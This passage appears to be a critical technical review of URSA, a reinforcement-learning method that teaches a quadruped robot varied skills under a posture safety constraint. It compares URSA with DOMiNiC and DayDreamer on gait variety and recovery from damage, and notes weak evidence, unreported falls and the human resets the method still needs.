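The original DOMiNiC required each skill to keep a set fraction of the expert's score in each of three reward groups: reaching a goal, regular motion, and style. The regular-motion group includes most of what other methods treat as safety, with terms for trunk tilt, high torques, and contact by parts other than the feet. A fraction of 0.8 lets a skill score up to a fifth lower than the expert in that group. Like URSA's first cost, this requirement limits a total over time rather than the worst moment.

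Cheng and colleagues also tried fractions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each group in simulation, and looser limits gave more variety in all three groups. The skills worked on the real Solo12, which jumped onto an 18 cm high box or walked around it. But training took place entirely in simulation and used about 390 million steps, more than a thousand times as many as URSA's five hours provide.

To compare DOMiNiC with URSA, Grillotti and colleagues rebuilt it on DayDreamer's world model. They gave it eight skills and required each to reach at least 90 per cent of the best policy's value.

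### Variety and damage recovery

In simulation, each method trained for a million steps, or almost 14 hours of robot time, without returning the robot to fixed starting states. Grillotti and colleagues then divided the space of average joint angles into cells and counted how many each method's skills reached. URSA reached four times as many as the baselines.

Much of this lead comes from the number of skills. DOMiNiC had eight and DayDreamer one, while URSA's target was 512, so the baselines had far fewer chances to fill a cell. The result shows that URSA's targets produce distinct gaits, which is an achievement for a single network, but not that URSA would cover more than another method with hundreds of skills.

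Damaging the robot is a better test of whether the variety is useful. Grillotti and colleagues disabled single joints, whole legs or pairs of legs, then used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose among URSA's skills. They allowed eight trials, the number needed to test each of DOMiNiC's skills once. They report that URSA beat all baselines in five of nine simulated scenarios and three of five real ones.

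In simulation, with five runs per method, URSA did better than both baselines when an upper leg joint failed. DOMiNiC did better with more severe damage, such as the loss of a whole leg. Few gaits may work with so much damage, and eight good ones can be more useful than a large collection of mixed quality. Eight trials are enough to test all of DOMiNiC's skills, but less than 2 per cent of URSA's 512. Grillotti and colleagues also ran every URSA skill in simulation to find the best one, which would be impractical on a damaged robot.

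They also attribute the weaker results to URSA's skills sharing one network and some relying on the same legs, so a single failure can spoil many skills at once. Hierarchical Trial and Error avoids this by storing movements that use different legs. URSA's features are meant to encourage such variety, but two numbers cannot describe four legs in much detail. Across all nine scenarios, URSA's performance still dropped less overall than the baselines' did.

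On the real robot, URSA outperformed DayDreamer without damage and in every damage scenario except the one where the back right leg failed. Grillotti and colleagues conclude that variety can help in reaching a better gait.

With two real runs, this evidence is thin. If two methods were equally good and each had two runs, both runs of the first would beat both runs of the second by chance one time in six. The scenarios are also not independent tests, because each training run supplied the skills for all of them. The simulated results are stronger evidence, but they are mixed.

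The robot also has little protection during trials after damage, because it learned its posture limit with an intact body and Intelligent Trial and Error has no safety term.

### No count of falls

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the number of falls, unsafe steps or human interventions. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for a method that Grillotti and colleagues describe as safe. The five hours could have included ten falls or several hundred without violating the constraint. Wu and colleagues at least marked on their training curve when their A1 fell on its back.

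The rising reward is some indirect evidence that the robot did not spend much of its time on the ground, because forward movement earns reward only when the uprightness score is above 0.7. But one long fall and many short ones could produce the same average reward, and the short ones may cause more damage.

The comparison with the baselines does not show what the safety constraint contributes either, because neither baseline removes only that constraint. Grillotti and colleagues describe DayDreamer as URSA without the skill-matching constraint, and DOMiNiC selects skills in a different way. The reward function already favors staying upright, so the safety constraint may have prevented many falls or hardly any. Finding out would require training the same robot with and without it and counting the falls in each case.

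Cui and colleagues (2026) used the same robot model but trained the skills in simulation, so their work doesn't help answer this question. The Adaptive & Intelligent Robotics Lab, where URSA originated, has since merged with groups from Oxford, University College London and Imperial to form a laboratory called BOLD.

### People at the edge of the arena

In an earlier version of the work, tested only in simulation, URSA stood for Unsupervised Reset-free Skill Acquisition. Grillotti and colleagues kept that name on their conference poster but acknowledge in the final paper that the method is not fully reset-free. A person had to bring the real robot back whenever it left the arena.

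The forward reward makes this problem worse because it favours walking ahead and penalises sideways movement and turning, so most skills carry the robot in the same direction relative to its body. Qutee could pick an archived move that led back to the centre, but an archive of forward gaits has few such moves. For example, a robot walking straight at an average of 0.1 m/s for five hours would cover 1.8 km, and in an arena 5 m long a person would have to turn it round about 360 times. The A1 often drifted off a straight line, so the true number may have been quite different.

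Grillotti and colleagues suggest adding a simple policy that walks the robot back. URSA's own velocity skills might be enough, since they include forward movement and turning. The software would also need the robot's position and a rule for when to switch, as Minitaur's scheduler had.

The posture limit also depends on people, because someone has to define the safe states before training. In the main task, the definition does not cover hot motors, hard landings or collisions with objects around the robot. Small reward penalties for speed, work and jerky motion may reduce some of these risks, but they do not impose a limit on them. Grillotti and colleagues propose learning the safety boundaries from data in future work.

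### Waiting for new skills to turn up

URSA also does not reward novelty or actively search for unseen skills. It spreads its archive over the features the robot has already produced and adds noise to its targets. If the robot never happens to lift its rear legs high, the archive will have no entry for that pose, and only the noise can move a target toward it.

This probably makes the search less risky than one that ranks candidates by novelty, since most targets stay close to poses that occurred in safe states. But it also makes coverage depend on chance discoveries during the five hours, and Grillotti and colleagues acknowledge that URSA may miss useful behaviours as a result.

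The choice of inputs also restricts the search, because the autoencoder can only separate behaviours that differ in the data it receives. Grillotti and colleagues expect that leaving out the rear joints would make rear-leg movement less varied and worsen recovery when a rear leg fails. They also say it is hard to predict which inputs will help with a given task.

URSA spends as much practice on skills that barely move the robot as on promising ones. It has only about 35 seconds of real data per skill, so this wastes scarce practice time. DOMiNiC avoids the waste by discarding every skill far below the expert's level, but this leaves it with fewer unusual gaits to fall back on when a joint fails.
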